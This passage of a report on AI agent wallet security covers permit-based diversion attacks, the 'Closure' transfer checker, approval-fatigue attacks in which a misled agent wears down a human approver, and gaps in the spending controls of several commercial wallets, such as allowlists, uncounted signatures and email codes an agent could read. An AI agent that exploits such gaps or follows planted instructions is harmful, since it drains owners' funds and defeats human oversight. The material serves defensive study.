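In one test, a permit passed the ordinary checks (simulation, an address allowlist and a comparison of details), but the attacker still diverted the money. The permit named the right merchant, token and amount (285.09 USDC), and its deadline of just under 31 hours fell within the period the user had approved. The attacker submitted it immediately, then waited until 32 days after the signature to move the money to an unrelated address. This worked because the deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit. The resulting approval doesn't expire, and whoever controls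 the approved address chooses where the money goes.

Closure works out every transfer a signed item could allow and rejects the item if any of them falls outside what the user approved. A wallet using this rule rejects every permit that would let a merchant withdraw money, whatever its details. It can still pay through signed authorisations that fix the payment's recipient, amount and time, and USDC supports these. Closure also rejects EIP-7702 delegations to unknown contracts.

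You et al. wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so they also ran a program that generated its own attacks. The program found no violation in anything Closure accepted, though it missed seven of the 56 unauthorised items in its sample. Closure accepted all 450 legitimate items, while the address allowlist refused 108 of them. Closure still relies on a correct record of what the user approved. If the user had approved a counterfeit token by mistake, Closure would allow the payment.

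### Human approval

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Alqithami describes how an attacker could exploit this by having a misled agent propose many harmless transactions until the approver stops reading them, then propose a similar one with a different recipient. Suggested countermeasures include a second approver for large amounts and software that points out unusual transactions. Asking for approval only when a payment is above a limit or goes to a new recipient would also keep requests rare enough for people to read them.

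The approver also needs an accurate preview. Alqithami recommends generating it from the exact data that the wallet will sign, so that compromised software can't show one transaction and sign another. This wouldn't have helped with the permit for 285.09 USDC, because every detail on the screen was correct. The preview would also have to show that the merchant could still take the money after the deadline.

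### What current wallets offer

Several companies sell agent wallets with some of these protections. Their documentation describes the rules but gives no figures for how many attacks the rules stop.

Circle, which issues USDC, limits an agent to 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets other caps. It counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, so an unlimited approval doesn't count as a payment of zero. But its contract allowlist checks only which contract the agent calls. If the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can approve any address to withdraw USDC, unless the owner adds a separate rule on recipients. The policies also don't affect approvals the wallet has already given.

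MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two settings. Guard Mode, the recommended one, restricts the agent to listed networks, addresses and recipients and limits how much value can leave the wallet in 24 hours. Anything outside these limits needs the owner's approval. Beast Mode removes the lists and the 24-hour limit and asks the owner only about transactions that a scanner flags as malicious or risky. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the 24-hour limit doesn't count signatures such as those for Permit2, a widely used contract for token permissions. Ghosh's system has much the same gap. However, MetaMask's *Architecture* says that other security measures apply to everything the agent signs. MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it had judged safe.

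Cobo's policy software reads only a transaction's address, function and values, so planted text can't change how it applies its rules. Cobo calls narrow contract allowlists the primary defence and says an attack succeeds only if the malicious destination is already on the list. In Ghosh's results, 40 attacks got past an allowlist through listed contracts, so this exception is serious. Cobo also sets financial caps, which *Spend limits* says are fixed once the agreement between owner and agent takes effect.

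The exchange Coinbase documents two versions of its agent wallet. One can pay only for online services that use x402, a protocol for automated payments, so a thief would have to pose as a paid service, much as the operator of the fake documentation site did. The other, described in *Agentic Wallet CLI*, can also send money to other addresses and trade tokens, within caps for each transaction and session.

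| Wallet | Main limits on the agent | How the limits can change |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Monthly cap of 100 USDC by default, with optional address lists | With a code sent by email |
| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Address lists and a 24-hour limit | With approval by email or phone |
| Cobo | Contract allowlist and financial caps | Caps are fixed once active |
| Coinbase, payments only | Pays x402 services, with caps per payment and session | Only by the owner, in the wallet's own interface |

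Approval by email protects the wallet only if the agent can't read the mailbox. An owner who also connects the agent to their email could give it access to the codes or links meant to restrain it.

Owners can also limit their losses by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. MetaMask gives the agent its own wallet, with no access to the owner's main one.
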